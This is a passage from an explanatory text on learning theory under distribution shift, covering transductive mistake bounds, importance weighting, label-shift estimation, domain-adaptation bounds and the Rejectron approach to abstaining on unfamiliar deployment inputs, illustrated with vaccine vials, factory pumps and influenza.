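The explicit lower bound is √d/10 mistakes, for d of at least 800. If d is 10,000, the learner can't guarantee fewer than 10 mistakes on any class, and on the most favourable classes it can guarantee at most some constant times 100. For some other classes, seeing the test inputs doesn't help at all. If a class contains every possible labelling of d points, the adversary can list those points and contradict the learner on each one.

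In the proof of the lower bound, the adversary can contradict the learner whenever the remaining rules disagree about an input. But if only one rule gives the contradicting label, only that rule remains afterwards, and the adversary can't force any more mistakes. It therefore contradicts the learner only if each label comes from at least a fraction ε of the remaining rules, where ε is 2 to the power −(√d)/2. Otherwise it gives the label that most of the remaining rules give.

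When d is 10,000, the adversary starts with 2^10,000 rules, and ε is 2^−50. Each contradiction divides the number of rules by at most 2^50. Over a list of about 20 million inputs, all the other rounds together can at most halve the number. If the list contains enough inputs to identify the correct rule, only one rule remains at the end. Getting from 2^10,000 rules to one takes about 200 mistakes.

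The adversary has to write the list before it knows what the learner will predict, so it simulates every course the game could take with up to 10 forced mistakes and includes the inputs each course would need. If the learner made no more than 10 mistakes, the list would identify the correct rule. But identifying that rule takes about 200 mistakes, so the learner must make more than 10.

For a class to need only order √d mistakes, a learner must be able to infer hard labels from easy ones. Chase and colleagues illustrate this with the number 53. Someone guessing its six binary digits, 110101, may get all six wrong. If the number is instead written as 64 digits with a single 1, whose position stands for 53, then guessing 0 every time causes at most one mistake, and the digits give the same information. Their classes contain sparse codes like this, so a learner can identify most of the rule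 from labels that it seldom gets wrong. They built these classes for the proof, with about 2ᵈ possible inputs, and it is not known whether an efficient algorithm can achieve the bound. The result therefore shows what is possible, but it is not a reason to expect the same saving from an ordinary model.

One recent extension brings the theory somewhat closer to practice. Majority voting requires the learner to know every rule in the class, which is seldom realistic. Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2025), in *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls in Online and Transductive Online Learning*, consider a learner that can only check whether some rule in the class fits a given set of labels. With the list of T inputs, it can reconstruct all the possible labellings and then do as well as if it knew the class. This takes about T^(v+1) checks, where v is the VC dimension. Without the list,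 even a learner that receives a fitting rule on request may make a number of mistakes exponential in d.

Hanneke and Wang (2026), in *Universal Multiclass Transductive Online Learning*, replace the single mistake bound for all sequences with a separate one for each sequence. They again find three cases, in which mistakes stay bounded, grow logarithmically, or cannot grow more slowly than the number of rounds. They also characterise which classes are learnable when the learner knows only the random process that generates the inputs, which is closer to the position of a developer who has past data but no future data.

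### Feedback and severity

The learner with a million vials makes only 19 errors because it finds out the correct label after every prediction. If it had to label the same million vials without feedback, all 1,000,001 labellings would remain possible. Its safest choice would be to put the limit in the middle of the list, and it could still mislabel 500,000 vials.

In practice, feedback is often late or missing. If a bank learns only at the end of the month which payments were fraudulent, it may repeat the same mistake on every similar payment until then. When a bank refuses a loan, it never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

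The bound of 19 also counts every mistake equally. Throwing away a usable dose is a small loss, while giving a patient a spoiled one may leave them unprotected. Majority voting doesn't account for this difference, and if it resolves ties in favour of "usable", all 19 mistakes could be approvals of spoiled doses. A more cautious learner could reject every vial it isn't certain about. It would never approve a spoiled dose, but if the list ran from the coldest vial to the warmest and all of them were usable, it would throw away all one million.

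## Which distribution shifts can unlabelled inputs correct?

Unlabelled deployment inputs show which inputs have become more or less common, but not their correct answers. They can correct a shift only if the developer knows what about the labels has stayed the same. Covariate shift and label shift can meet this condition, but concept shift does not. Wu, Winston and colleagues (2019) write in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* that adaptation is impossible without assumptions, but that strict conditions such as covariate or label shift make principled methods possible.

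### Reweighting examples under covariate shift

Under covariate shift, the old labels are still correct, but the training set contains the inputs in the wrong proportions. Importance weighting corrects this by giving more weight to training examples whose inputs have become more common. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) credits the covariate shift assumption to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira and considers the assumption plausible for X-rays from two similar machines, because doctors would probably make the same diagnosis from either image.

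Let e(x) be the chance that a rule answers input x wrongly. The correct answers have not changed, so e(x) is the same in training and deployment. The rule's error rate in deployment is therefore

Σ Q(x)·e(x) = Σ P(x)·w(x)·e(x), where w(x) = Q(x)/P(x).

The right-hand side is an average over training inputs, so a developer with n labelled examples can estimate it by adding up the weights of the examples that the rule gets wrong and dividing by n. A learner can then choose the rule with the lowest weighted error. The method works only if every input that occurs in deployment also has some chance of occurring in training, since otherwise w(x) would involve dividing by zero.

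The weights depend only on the inputs, so estimating them requires no deployment labels. One way to estimate them is to train a second classifier to distinguish training inputs from deployment inputs, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier estimates that an input came from deployment with probability s, the input's weight is s/(1 − s).

Suppose a factory measures its pumps' vibration on a scale from 0 to 100, and its labelled readings are spread evenly across the scale. Pumps are healthy below 70 and faulty between 70 and 90. Pumps above 90 are also healthy, because a pump running at full speed vibrates this much harmlessly. The alarm has a single cut-off and treats every reading above it as a fault. The best cut-off is 70, which misclassifies 10% of the readings, while a cut-off of 100 would misclassify 20%.

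A new plant runs its pumps only at full speed, so all its readings lie between 90 and 100. With the cut-off at 70, they all set off false alarms. Importance weighting gives the old readings above 90 a weight of 10 and all the others a weight of zero. The best cut-off is then 100, which makes no errors at the new plant. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) uses an abstract version of this example to show how much reweighting can gain. Reweighting helps here because no single cut-off classifies every reading correctly, so the learner has to choose which readings to get wrong. An alarm with two cut-offs could classify them all correctly, and with enough data it would not need the weights.

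### Large weights and missing examples

Weighting becomes unreliable when a region that was rare in training is common in deployment. Suppose region B has probability 0.0001 in training and 0.1 in deployment, and region A contains everything else. The weight is 0.1/0.0001 = 1,000 in B and about 0.9 in A.

Among 10,000 labelled examples, on average one comes from B, and it carries about a tenth of the total weight. If the model is wrong about a fifth of the inputs in B, the region adds 2 percentage points to its error in deployment. But an estimate of that contribution from a single example can only be 0 or 10 points.

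Statisticians measure this loss by the effective sample size, which is the number of examples divided by the average squared weight. The average squared weight here is 0.0001 × 1,000² + 0.9999 × 0.9², or about 101. The 10,000 labelled examples therefore carry about as much information as 100 examples from the deployment distribution.

There is also a 37% chance that none of the 10,000 examples comes from B, which leaves nothing to reweight. A developer who computed the effective sample size from such a sample would get 10,000, because all the weights are equal, even though the sample contains no information about a tenth of the deployment inputs. The unlabelled inputs do show this gap, and a learner that may abstain could refuse to answer on inputs from B.

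The weights may also be wrong. In region B, the second classifier should give s = 0.999. If it gives 0.998 instead, the weight drops from 1,000 to 499. Ben-David (2012) warns in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* that learning the ratio for every individual input may take unrealistically large samples from the deployment distribution.

### Estimating class frequencies under label shift

Correcting label shift, which Kouw and Loog (2018) call prior shift in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, means estimating how common each class has become. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) proposed a way to do this with any existing classifier, even an inaccurate one, as long as its predictions carry some information about the class.

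Suppose a model for influenza flags 90% of the patients who have it and 10% of those who don't. Patients in each group look the same as before, so these two rates stay the same during an outbreak. If a share π of patients has influenza, the model should flag a share of

0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.1 + 0.8π.

If the model flags 26% of this month's patients, π is (0.26 − 0.1)/0.8, or 20%. With more than two classes, the rates form a confusion matrix, which lists how often the model predicts each class for members of each true class. Multiplying this matrix by the class frequencies gives the frequencies of the predictions, so the developer can invert the matrix to recover the class frequencies from the predictions. This fails if the model's prediction rates are the same for two classes.

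Once the developer knows the new frequencies, correcting the model is simple. Suppose 5% of the training patients had influenza, compared with 20% of the patients at deployment. The developer can retrain with a weight of 0.20/0.05 = 4 on the training patients with influenza and 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, on the rest. If the model produces accurate probabilities, the developer can instead multiply the predicted odds of influenza by 4/0.84 = 4.75. A patient whose symptoms used to mean a 25% chance of influenza now has a 61% chance.

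All of this assumes that influenza patients look the same as before. Suppose a new strain causes milder symptoms and the model flags only half of the patients who have it. If 40% of patients are ill, the model flags 0.5 × 40% + 0.1 × 60%, which is again 26%. The developer would conclude that 20% were ill, half the true figure. Some violations can be detected from the flagged share, because it would always be between 10% and 90% if the assumption held. A developer who also looks at the symptoms may notice that they fit no mixture of the two old groups.

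### Why the method fails for rare classes

Now suppose the same model is used to detect a disease that one patient in 1,000 has. Among 10,000 patients it should flag 1,008 on average, compared with 1,000 if nobody had the disease. But the number flagged varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 30, so a difference of eight is too small to detect. The estimated prevalence has a standard deviation of 0.38 percentage points, nearly four times the true prevalence of 0.1%, and is negative in about four samples out of ten.

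The developer would need about 570,000 unlabelled patients to bring the standard deviation of the estimated prevalence down to half the true prevalence. The developer would also need a very accurate estimate of the false-positive rate. If the rate is really 10.1% and the developer assumes 10%, the estimated prevalence is too high by 0.125 percentage points, which is more than the prevalence itself. Measuring the rate precisely enough would take more than half a million labelled healthy patients.

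A more specific model would give a much better estimate. If its false-positive rate were one in 10,000, it would flag about ten of the 10,000 patients, nine of them ill, and the standard deviation of the estimate would be about 0.035%. But by the rule of three, a developer would need to test 30,000 healthy patients without a false positive to show that the rate was that low. The method also requires a model that recognises the rare class, so it is of little use when the model's problem is that it misses that class.

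### Two worlds with the same data

Reweighting fixed the alarm at the new plant because a reading above 90 meant the same there as at the old factory. If the new plant instead had an older kind of pump, in which such a reading means a worn bearing, this would be a concept shift. The weighted cut-off of 100 would miss every fault, while the original cut-off of 70 would catch them all. Ben-David and colleagues pair these two cases to show that reweighting can turn a perfect rule into one that is always wrong.

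The developer has the same labelled readings from the old factory and the same unlabelled readings from the new plant in both cases, so a learner must classify the new readings the same way in both. If it classes a share *a* of them as faulty, its error rate is *a* with the newer pumps and 1 − *a* with the older ones. The two rates add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more. Extra unlabelled readings, a better algorithm or a random choice would not change this.

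The learner can still choose which mistake to risk. If a false alarm leads to an inspection and a missed fault destroys the pump, it may be sensible to treat every reading as a fault. But that choice depends on the consequences of each mistake, not on the readings from the new plant.

### A bound with one unmeasurable term

Real shifts are seldom as extreme as this, and a developer would like to know how much a given shift can hurt. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010) studied when a rule learned from one distribution does well on another. Their best-known bound says that for every rule h in the hypothesis class,

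err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + ½d(P, Q) + λ.

The first term is the rule's error in training. The second term, half the divergence between P and Q, is the largest difference, for any pair of rules in the class, between the share of training inputs on which the two rules disagree and the share of deployment inputs on which they disagree. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of training error and deployment error that any single rule in the class achieves.

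To prove the bound, let h* be the rule that achieves λ. If h is wrong about a deployment input, then either h* is wrong too or the two rules disagree. The deployment error of h is therefore at most that of h* plus the rate at which they disagree in deployment. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement in training by at most ½d. They can disagree about a training input only if one of them is wrong about it, so the rate in training is at most err_P(h) + err_P(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

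Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate the divergence. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) explains that the developer can do this by training a classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs. Each candidate classifier sorts inputs by whether two rules from the original class disagree on them. If the best candidate does no better than guessing, the estimated divergence is zero. If it separates the two sets perfectly, half the divergence is 1 and the bound is useless.

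The estimate also needs an allowance for sampling error. For a class with VC dimension two, such as the intervals, the allowance is about 26 percentage points at 95% confidence with 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each source. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 1.5 billion inputs from each source. A developer therefore can't use this bound to rule out failures that affect one input in 1,000 or fewer.

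Estimating λ normally requires labels from deployment. For the pumps, λ is 20% if the new plant has the newer kind and 10% if it has the older kind. The divergence term is 90% either way, because 90% of the old readings lie outside the range of the new ones. With the cut-off at 70, the bound is therefore above 100% in both cases, although the true error is 100% in one and zero in the other.

### Why covariate shift is not enough

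If the divergence and λ are both small, a rule that does well in training also does well in deployment, even if the learner ignored the deployment inputs. The impossibility theorems of Ben-David and colleagues show that assuming covariate shift can't replace either condition.

The construction uses inputs that never occur in both places. For example, the old factory's sensors might record only odd hundredths of a unit and the new plant's only even ones. Covariate shift then holds whatever the labels at the new plant are, because the two places share no reading whose correct label could have changed.

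Suppose first that readings at both sites cover the whole scale evenly and that every old reading is healthy. Any stretch of the scale contains almost the same share of each site's readings, so the divergence is close to zero. But the new readings could all be healthy or all faulty, and the developer has no evidence either way. Covariate shift and a small divergence are therefore not enough.

In a variant of the earlier example, all the new plant's readings still lie above 90, but readings have odd hundredths at the old factory and even hundredths at the new plant. The new readings could again all be healthy or all be faulty without violating covariate shift. In both cases some cut-off does fairly well at both sites, and Ben-David and colleagues can make λ as small as they like by narrowing the top two bands. So a small λ and covariate shift together are not enough either. In both theorems,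 for every learner and any number of examples, some labelling gives the learner an error rate of at least 50% with probability at least one half.

It is reasonable to assume that two readings a hundredth apart have the same label, but this is an additional assumption about how smoothly labels change from one input to the next. Covariate shift does not constrain how the labels of neighbouring inputs are related. The odd and even hundredths look contrived, but a lack of shared inputs is not unusual, since a hospital will hardly ever receive exactly the same scan twice. Ben-David and colleagues point out that when there are far more possible inputs than examples, almost any pattern of labels is compatible with covariate shift. According to *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, guarantees require not only covariate shift but also either overlap between the two sets of inputs or a known form for the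 function that produces the labels.

### How many unlabelled inputs are enough?

Even when the training and deployment distributions overlap, the learner has to find out where they do. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) shows that this can take a very large number of examples in a problem that otherwise looks easy.

Suppose patients answer 100 yes/no questions. In the training data every combination of answers is equally common, and half the combinations mean that the patient is ill, in no discernible pattern. A new clinic receives either only ill patients or only healthy ones. Given this information, the learner only has to choose between two rules, "everyone is ill" and "everyone is healthy". Covariate shift holds, one of the two rules is perfect at the new clinic, and no combination is more than twice as common there as in training. The divergence is zero,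 because the two rules give opposite predictions for every patient, both in training and at the clinic.

The learner can only make progress by finding a new patient whose 100 answers all match those of a labelled one. This is a version of the birthday problem. If there are N possible inputs, an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ requires at least √((1 − 2(ε + δ))·N) labelled and unlabelled examples combined. With 100 questions and both ε and δ at 10%, that is about 870 trillion patients, whereas a single labelled patient from the new clinic would be enough.

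The second half of the paper shows that almost all of the large sample can be unlabelled if the learner knows a class that contains a perfect rule for the deployment distribution. The learner then needs about as many labelled examples as in ordinary learning, and this number depends on the VC dimension but not on N. The algorithm for continuous inputs divides the input space into small boxes and discards every labelled example in a box that contains no deployment input. It then picks the rule that best fits the remaining examples. For the pumps, it would discard all the old readings below 90, much as importance weighting gives them a weight of zero.

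This result assumes that the correct label doesn't change within a small distance, called the margin, and that every relevant box has at least half as much probability in training as in deployment. The number of boxes grows very quickly with the number of features, and the required number of unlabelled inputs grows at least in proportion to the number of boxes. With ten features scaled from 0 to 1 and a margin of 0.1, there are about 10¹⁵ boxes.

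In other problems, a few unlabelled inputs are enough. Suppose a warehouse alarm should sound at −10 °C and at 30 °C but not at 10 °C, and its hardware allows only one cut-off, so it can warn of cold or heat but not both. The training data contain all three temperatures equally often, so they don't show which warning to give up. A new warehouse is at 10 °C half the time and at one of the two extremes the other half. Ten unlabelled readings would reveal which extreme it is with a probability of 99.9%. Redko and colleagues present a theorem that uses this arrangement to prove that no amount of labelled training data can replace the deployment inputs. The training data already give the right answer for every temperature, but the deployment inputs are needed to determine which errors will matter.

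### Matching representations

Many methods for neural networks try to reduce the divergence. A network first converts each input into a list of numbers, called its representation, and then classifies the representation. Developers can train it both to classify the training examples correctly and to make the representations of training and deployment inputs indistinguishable. Wu and colleagues note that researchers often justify this as reducing two of the three terms in the bound. But this training can increase the third term, λ.

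*On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao et al., 2019) gives a counterexample that fits the vaccine vials. Suppose the vaccine stays usable between 2 and 10 °C. The training vials are spread evenly from 0 to 4 °C, and the deployment vials range from 8 to 12 °C. A rule that accepts vials between 2 and 10 °C classifies every vial in both groups correctly.

The two groups match perfectly if each vial is represented by how far its temperature lies above its group's minimum, because both groups then cover the range from 0 to 4 evenly. In training, vials above 2 on this scale are usable and those below are spoiled. The labels are reversed in deployment, where the warmer vials are the spoiled ones, so a rule that is right about every training vial is wrong about every deployment vial. The original temperatures allowed a perfect rule, but the new representation discards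 the information that rule needs. A developer who saw only the zero training error and the perfect match would have no warning of the failure.

Matching also causes errors when class frequencies change. If the representations match exactly, any rule based on them gives a positive answer equally often in training and deployment. Suppose half the training patients are ill but only 20% of the deployment patients are. A rule that is perfect in training calls half the deployment patients ill, so it is wrong about at least 30% of them. Zhao and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off. Wu and colleagues propose a looser form of matching, in which the representations of deployment inputs must fall where training examples are common but need not occur in the same proportions. This avoids the errors forced by changed class frequencies, but it doesn't prevent the reversal in the vial example,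 where the proportions already match.

### Weaker assumptions and a few labels

The impossibility theorems require a learner to succeed for every combination of training distribution, deployment distribution and labelling rule that fits the assumptions, however unlikely. Recent theory relaxes this by assigning a probability to each combination and requiring the learner to do well only on average. Unlabelled inputs can then help if certain input patterns tend to occur with certain labelling rules.

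Suppose 80% of the plants a company has equipped use newer pumps. Readings bunch together near 98 at 90% of the plants with older pumps, but at only 10% of those with newer pumps. A developer who sees this bunching at a new plant should lower the probability of newer pumps from 80% to 31%, and so treat the high readings as faults. The unlabelled readings now differ on average between the two worlds. But the probabilities come from earlier plants where somebody checked the pumps, so the method depends on labels from previous deployments.

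Extra information about the training examples could also weaken the usual assumptions. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* studies this for variables that are available only during training. For example, radiologists might have marked the abnormalities on each training X-ray. If the diagnosis depends only on those abnormalities, and a model can find them in images from both machines, the two sets of images may need to share only the abnormalities, not the same pixels. The developer then has to trust that the model still recognises the abnormalities in images from the new machine.

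Labelling a few deployment inputs avoids much of this guesswork. *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) shows how the achievable error depends on the number of labelled examples from each distribution and on a "transfer exponent", which describes the difference between the distributions. If the exponent is 2, an error of 0.01% on the training distribution guarantees only an error of about 1% in deployment. In problems without noise, 10,000 training labels then reduce error roughly as much as 100 deployment labels, ignoring constant factors.

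Unlabelled inputs can help an expert choose which deployment inputs to label. In the two-region example, the training data would need a million labelled examples to contain about 100 from region B. An expert who labelled deployment inputs at random would need to label about 1,000 to get as many, but only 100 if they first used the unlabelled inputs to identify region B.

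## Can a learner tell which deployment inputs it should refuse?

A learner can keep its errors to a small share of the deployment inputs by refusing to answer some of them, however much the deployment distribution Q differs from the training distribution P. The learner must see those inputs before deciding which to refuse, and its hypothesis class must contain the correct rule. The guarantee limits the share of errors, so it works well against failures that have become common but poorly against those that are still rare.

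Labelling a few deployment inputs is often simpler, but it isn't always possible. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of an online platform that trains its filter on public messages. The filter also has to sort private messages, which privacy rules may forbid anyone to read and label.

### Why the learner has to see the inputs

In the vaccine example, the laboratory found that vials at 3 and 6 °C were usable and vials at −2 and 13 °C were spoiled. A learner that refuses every vial between −2 and 3 °C and every vial between 6 and 13 °C makes no errors on any batch, and it can choose this policy without seeing the batch.

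Now suppose the laboratory has tested 10,000 vials, each at a different temperature, and all of them were spoiled. The safe range could lie in any of the 10,001 gaps below, between and above the tested temperatures. If the learner refuses every vial whose label is in doubt, it refuses every vial at an untested temperature. If it calls every vial spoiled, it will be wrong about the whole batch when the clinics store all their vials in the safe range.

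The learner can avoid this problem by using the clinics' own temperatures. Suppose the clinics also have 10,000 vials. The learner counts how many of these fall in each gap, refuses the vials in any gap that holds more than 100, and calls the rest spoiled. The safe range lies inside a single gap, so at most 100 answers are wrong. At most 99 gaps can hold more than 100 vials, and an average gap covers about one in 10,000 vials from the laboratory's source. The learner would therefore refuse only about 1% of future vials from that source, or about 6% if someone had deliberately filled the widest gaps.

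Goldwasser and colleagues note that if P and Q can be anything, no learner can give such a guarantee without unlabelled test inputs, even for a class as simple as intervals.

### PQ learning

They call the general goal PQ learning. The learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q. It produces a rule h and a set S of inputs on which it is willing to answer. Two quantities measure its performance:

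- err_Q is the probability that an input from Q lies in S and h is wrong about it.
- rej_P is the probability that an input from P lies outside S, so that the learner refuses it.

Once n is large enough, a PQ learner must keep the sum of the two below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for every P, every Q and every correct rule in the class.

The error rate here is a share of all deployment inputs, including the refused ones. If a model answers 10% of inputs and errs on 2% of all inputs, 20% of its answers are wrong.

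The definition limits refusals on P, although a user would care more about refusals in deployment. No learner can guarantee that refusals in deployment will be few. If every patient at a new clinic has a disease that was absent from the training data, the model should refuse them all. Some limit is still necessary because, as *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) points out, a model that always abstains would satisfy any guarantee about errors alone.

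The limit on P also carries over to deployment to the extent that the two distributions overlap:

rej_Q ≤ rej_P + TV(P, Q).

Total variation distance (TV) is the share of inputs from P that one would have to replace to get a sample from Q. If a model refuses 1% of training inputs and a tenth of those in deployment are new, it refuses at most 11% of deployment inputs.

### How Rejectron works

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, uses disagreement between rules as its reason to refuse. It has four steps:

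1. Fit a rule h to the labelled training examples.
2. Among the rules that agree with h on every training example, find the one that disagrees with h about the most test inputs, leaving out those already refused.
3. If this rival disagrees with h about no more than a share ε of the test inputs, stop.
4. Otherwise, refuse every input on which the two disagree and go back to step 2.

Suppose that the learner has the laboratory's original four results, that h accepts vials between 0.5 and 9.5 °C, and that ε is 5%. The clinics send 1,000 vials:

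| Temperature | Vials | Answer of h |
|---|---|---|
| −2 to 0.5 °C | 30 | spoiled |
| 0.5 to 3 °C | 10 | usable |
| 3 to 6 °C | 730 | usable |
| 6 to 9.5 °C | 30 | usable |
| 9.5 to 13 °C | 200 | spoiled |

The first rival accepts everything between −2 and 13 °C. It fits all four laboratory results but disagrees with h about 230 vials, so Rejectron refuses those. The next rival accepts only vials between 3 and 6 °C and disagrees with h about 40 of the remaining vials. Those are only 4% of the batch, so Rejectron stops and answers all 770 remaining vials. The laboratory results are as inconclusive about those 40 vials as about the 230, but Rejectron answers the 40 because that many errors would be within the error tolerance ε.

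Any program that finds the best-fitting rule for a set of labelled examples can carry out step 2. The developer gives it an artificial data set containing n + 1 copies of every training example, labelled by h, and one copy of each test input not yet refused, with the opposite of h's label. If a rule gets one training example wrong, this adds more errors than it could avoid by matching the labels of all the test inputs. The best-fitting rule therefore agrees with h on all the training examples and contradicts it on as many test inputs as possible.

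### Why errors and refusals are both limited

Errors are limited because the correct rule is itself a possible rival to h. It agrees with h on every training example, since h made no mistakes there. If h were wrong about more than a share ε of the inputs it still answers, the correct rule would disagree with h on every input h got wrong, and the algorithm would not have stopped. The error rate on the batch is therefore certain to be at most ε.

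Each round of refusals removes more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The refused region therefore depends on at most 2/ε rules, including h. Each rule can label 2n given inputs in at most (2n)^d ways, where d is the VC dimension, so at most (2n)^(2d/ε) different refused regions are possible.

Now compare the n training inputs with n fresh inputs from P. Rejectron never refuses a training input, because every rival agrees with h on all of them. Suppose that some region contains k of the 2n inputs. Both groups come from the same source, so the chance that all k belong to the fresh group is at most 2^(−k). The chance that this happens for any of the possible regions is at most (2n)^(2d/ε)·2^(−k). Setting this equal to δ and dividing k by n gives

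share of fresh inputs refused ≤ (1/n)·[(2d/ε)·log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)].

Neither part of the argument depends on where the test inputs come from. An adversary who knows h, the training data and the algorithm may replace any part of an ordinary batch with inputs of its choice. The error limit still applies to the whole batch, and the refusal limit to the inputs the adversary left alone. Rejectron is deterministic, so the adversary can even work out beforehand what it will refuse.

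However, the adversary has to commit to the batch before the algorithm chooses what to refuse. Otherwise, it could look for an accepted input that h answers wrongly and submit it repeatedly. A developer who faces spammers therefore has to rerun the algorithm on each new batch.

### What the bounds require

The version of the guarantee for future inputs from Q, rather than for the batch itself, uses

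ε* = √(8d·ln(2n)/n) + 8·ln(16/δ)/n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron errs on at most 2ε* of inputs from the deployment distribution Q and refuses at most ε* of inputs from the training distribution P. If d is 2, n is 10,000 and δ is 5%, it could err on up to 26% of deployment inputs and refuse up to 13% of training inputs. With the same d and δ, lowering the error limit to 0.1% takes about 1.4 billion labelled examples and as many unlabelled inputs.

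The limits for the batch itself are tighter, at about 7.6% each for the same d, n and δ, and can be adjusted through ε. A lower ε means fewer errors and more refusals. The table gives the highest share of ordinary inputs that Rejectron may refuse, for d = 2 and 95% confidence.

| Errors permitted in the batch | n = 10,000 | n = 1 million | n = 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.5% | 0.17% | 0.002% |
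| 1% | 57% | 0.84% | 0.011% |
| 0.1% | no limit | 8.4% | 0.11% |
| 0.01% | no limit | 84% | 1.1% |

To rule out every error in the batch, ε must be below 1/n. The formula then allows the algorithm to refuse everything, however large n is. These are worst-case figures, and the actual error and refusal rates can be much lower. In the all-spoiled example, counting gaps limited errors to 1% and refusals to between 1% and 6% with only 10,000 labels.

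For future inputs, the proof requires ε to be at least about as large as the balanced value, so a developer can use the trade-off to get fewer refusals by accepting more errors, but not to reduce errors.

The main drawback of PQ learning is that errors and refusals can shrink more slowly as n grows, and better algorithms can't remove it. When P and Q are the same, errors shrink roughly in proportion to d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that in PQ learning, for some classes, errors and refusals together can't shrink faster than √(d/n), even with unlimited unlabelled inputs.

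The pharmacy from the worst-case argument shows why. After 10,000 labelled questions, about 37 of its 100 rare drugs, each the subject of one question in 10,000, still have no label. Suppose that at most one rare drug is unsafe with alcohol, which makes the VC dimension one, and that customers at a new branch ask only about the rare drugs, equally often. If none of the labelled drugs is unsafe, the learner has two options:

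- It can refuse questions about all 37 drugs. It then refuses 0.37% of questions at the old pharmacy, possibly for nothing.
- It can call all 37 safe. If one of them isn't, 1% of its answers at the new branch are wrong.

Both rates are on the order of √(1/10,000), or 1%. More unlabelled questions wouldn't help, because the learner already has the frequency of customer questions about each drug.

### Refusing without labels

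A variant called URejectron uses no labels. In each round it looks for two rules that agree on every training input but disagree on many test inputs, and it refuses the test inputs on which they disagree. Its guarantees for the batch are nearly the same as Rejectron's. It also works with more than two classes and with any separately trained classifier that fits the training data.

However, URejectron can refuse inputs unnecessarily. In the vial example, one interval could cover only the gap between 3 and 6 °C and another only the gap between 6 and 13 °C. Both classify all four vials in the training data as spoiled, but they disagree about 960 of the clinics' vials. URejectron would refuse all 960, including the 730 between 3 and 6 °C that the laboratory's results show to be usable.

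Goldwasser and colleagues tested the simplest form of URejectron, with a single round, on handwritten letters. The training set had 7,000 images of each of eight lower-case letters. Each of the two test sets had 48,000 images, half of which were new lower-case letters. For the other half of the first set, they took the first image of each letter that their classifier misread and made 3,000 copies of it, changing one pixel slightly in each copy. The other half of the second set was capital letters.

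They trained a second classifier to tell training images from test images, and refused to classify the test images that looked least like training images. With a suitable threshold, the method refused few ordinary letters and misclassified few of the test letters it accepted.

For comparison, they ran SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to abstain from the training data alone.

| | Refused | Errors |
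|---|---|---|
| Ordinary letters | 21.1% | 0.02% |
| With capitals | 45.9% | 0.81% |
| With repeated errors | 24.0% | 76.8% |

SelectiveNet did very well on the capital letters, which look odd individually, but failed on the repeated errors. It almost never misread half of the test set, so the 76.8% error rate is too high to cover the whole set and presumably describes only part of it.

The experiment supports the idea, but it was an easy test because thousands of near-identical copies are simple to recognise as a group. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a classifier of this kind can miss a cluster that lies close to ordinary inputs. This is why the full algorithms search for rules that disagree.

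### Paying for each refusal

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (OOD means "out of distribution"), avoid the √(d/n) term by scoring differently, with a fixed loss of α for each refusal and 1 for each error. Their learner doesn't know which rule in the version space is correct, so it chooses the set of refusals that minimises the highest total loss any of those rules would imply. It can calculate this using only the training data and the unlabelled test inputs.

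To see why this works, imagine that somebody gave the learner a list of the test inputs that did not come from P. It could refuse exactly those and pay α for each. The remaining inputs would be like fresh training inputs, so h would make few errors on them whichever rule was correct. The learner has no such list, but the set it chooses has a worst-case cost at least as low as the list would have. Its expected cost per input is at most

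α·TV(P, Q) + 2d·log₂(3n)/n.

With d = 2 and n = 10,000, the last term is 0.6%. If a tenth of the deployment inputs are new and a refusal counts a twentieth as much as an error, the total is at most 1.1%. The expected error rate is therefore also at most 1.1%, far better than 26%. But the total could also consist entirely of refusals, in which case the learner could refuse up to 22% of all inputs.

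Kalai and Kanade avoid the lower bound because they don't separately guarantee few refusals on P. Their learner can refuse questions about the 37 unlabelled drugs at the pharmacy's new branch, and refusing the same questions at the old pharmacy doesn't count against it. Their bound also applies to the average over many batches. A bound that holds with high probability for a single batch needs an extra term of order α/√n, because the number of new inputs varies by chance.

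They also show when refusing is wasteful. Suppose that half the training patients were women and a new clinic treats only women. The total variation distance between the two patient populations is 50%, but the model's error rate at most doubles. With the same penalties, the bound above gives 3.1%, while a refined version that accounts for the overlap gives 1.2%.

### Small changes to ordinary inputs

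If an adversary can only alter each input slightly, the learner may not need to refuse anything. In *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees*, the test inputs are drawn from the training distribution, and an adversary who knows everything then moves each one by at most a distance γ. The learner sees the altered batch and has to label all of it.

Suppose the clinics' thermometers can be wrong by up to 1 °C. The learner looks for an interval that fits the laboratory's results and whose limits are at least 1 °C from every temperature recorded in the laboratory and at the clinics. Such an interval gives each vial the same label at its recorded temperature as at its true one, although the learner never sees the true one. If d is 2 and n is 10,000, the expected error rate is at most about 0.3%.

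This approach requires a stronger assumption. A suitable interval is guaranteed to exist only if every true temperature is at least 2 °C from the correct limits, which is twice the thermometer's error. Known inductive methods don't need this extra margin, but the number of examples they require grows exponentially with the VC dimension, and nobody can run them in practice.

This guarantee doesn't cover a spammer who replaces a thousand ordinary posts with copies of one image, because a copy can be very far from the post it replaces.

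### Faster algorithms and sequences of actions

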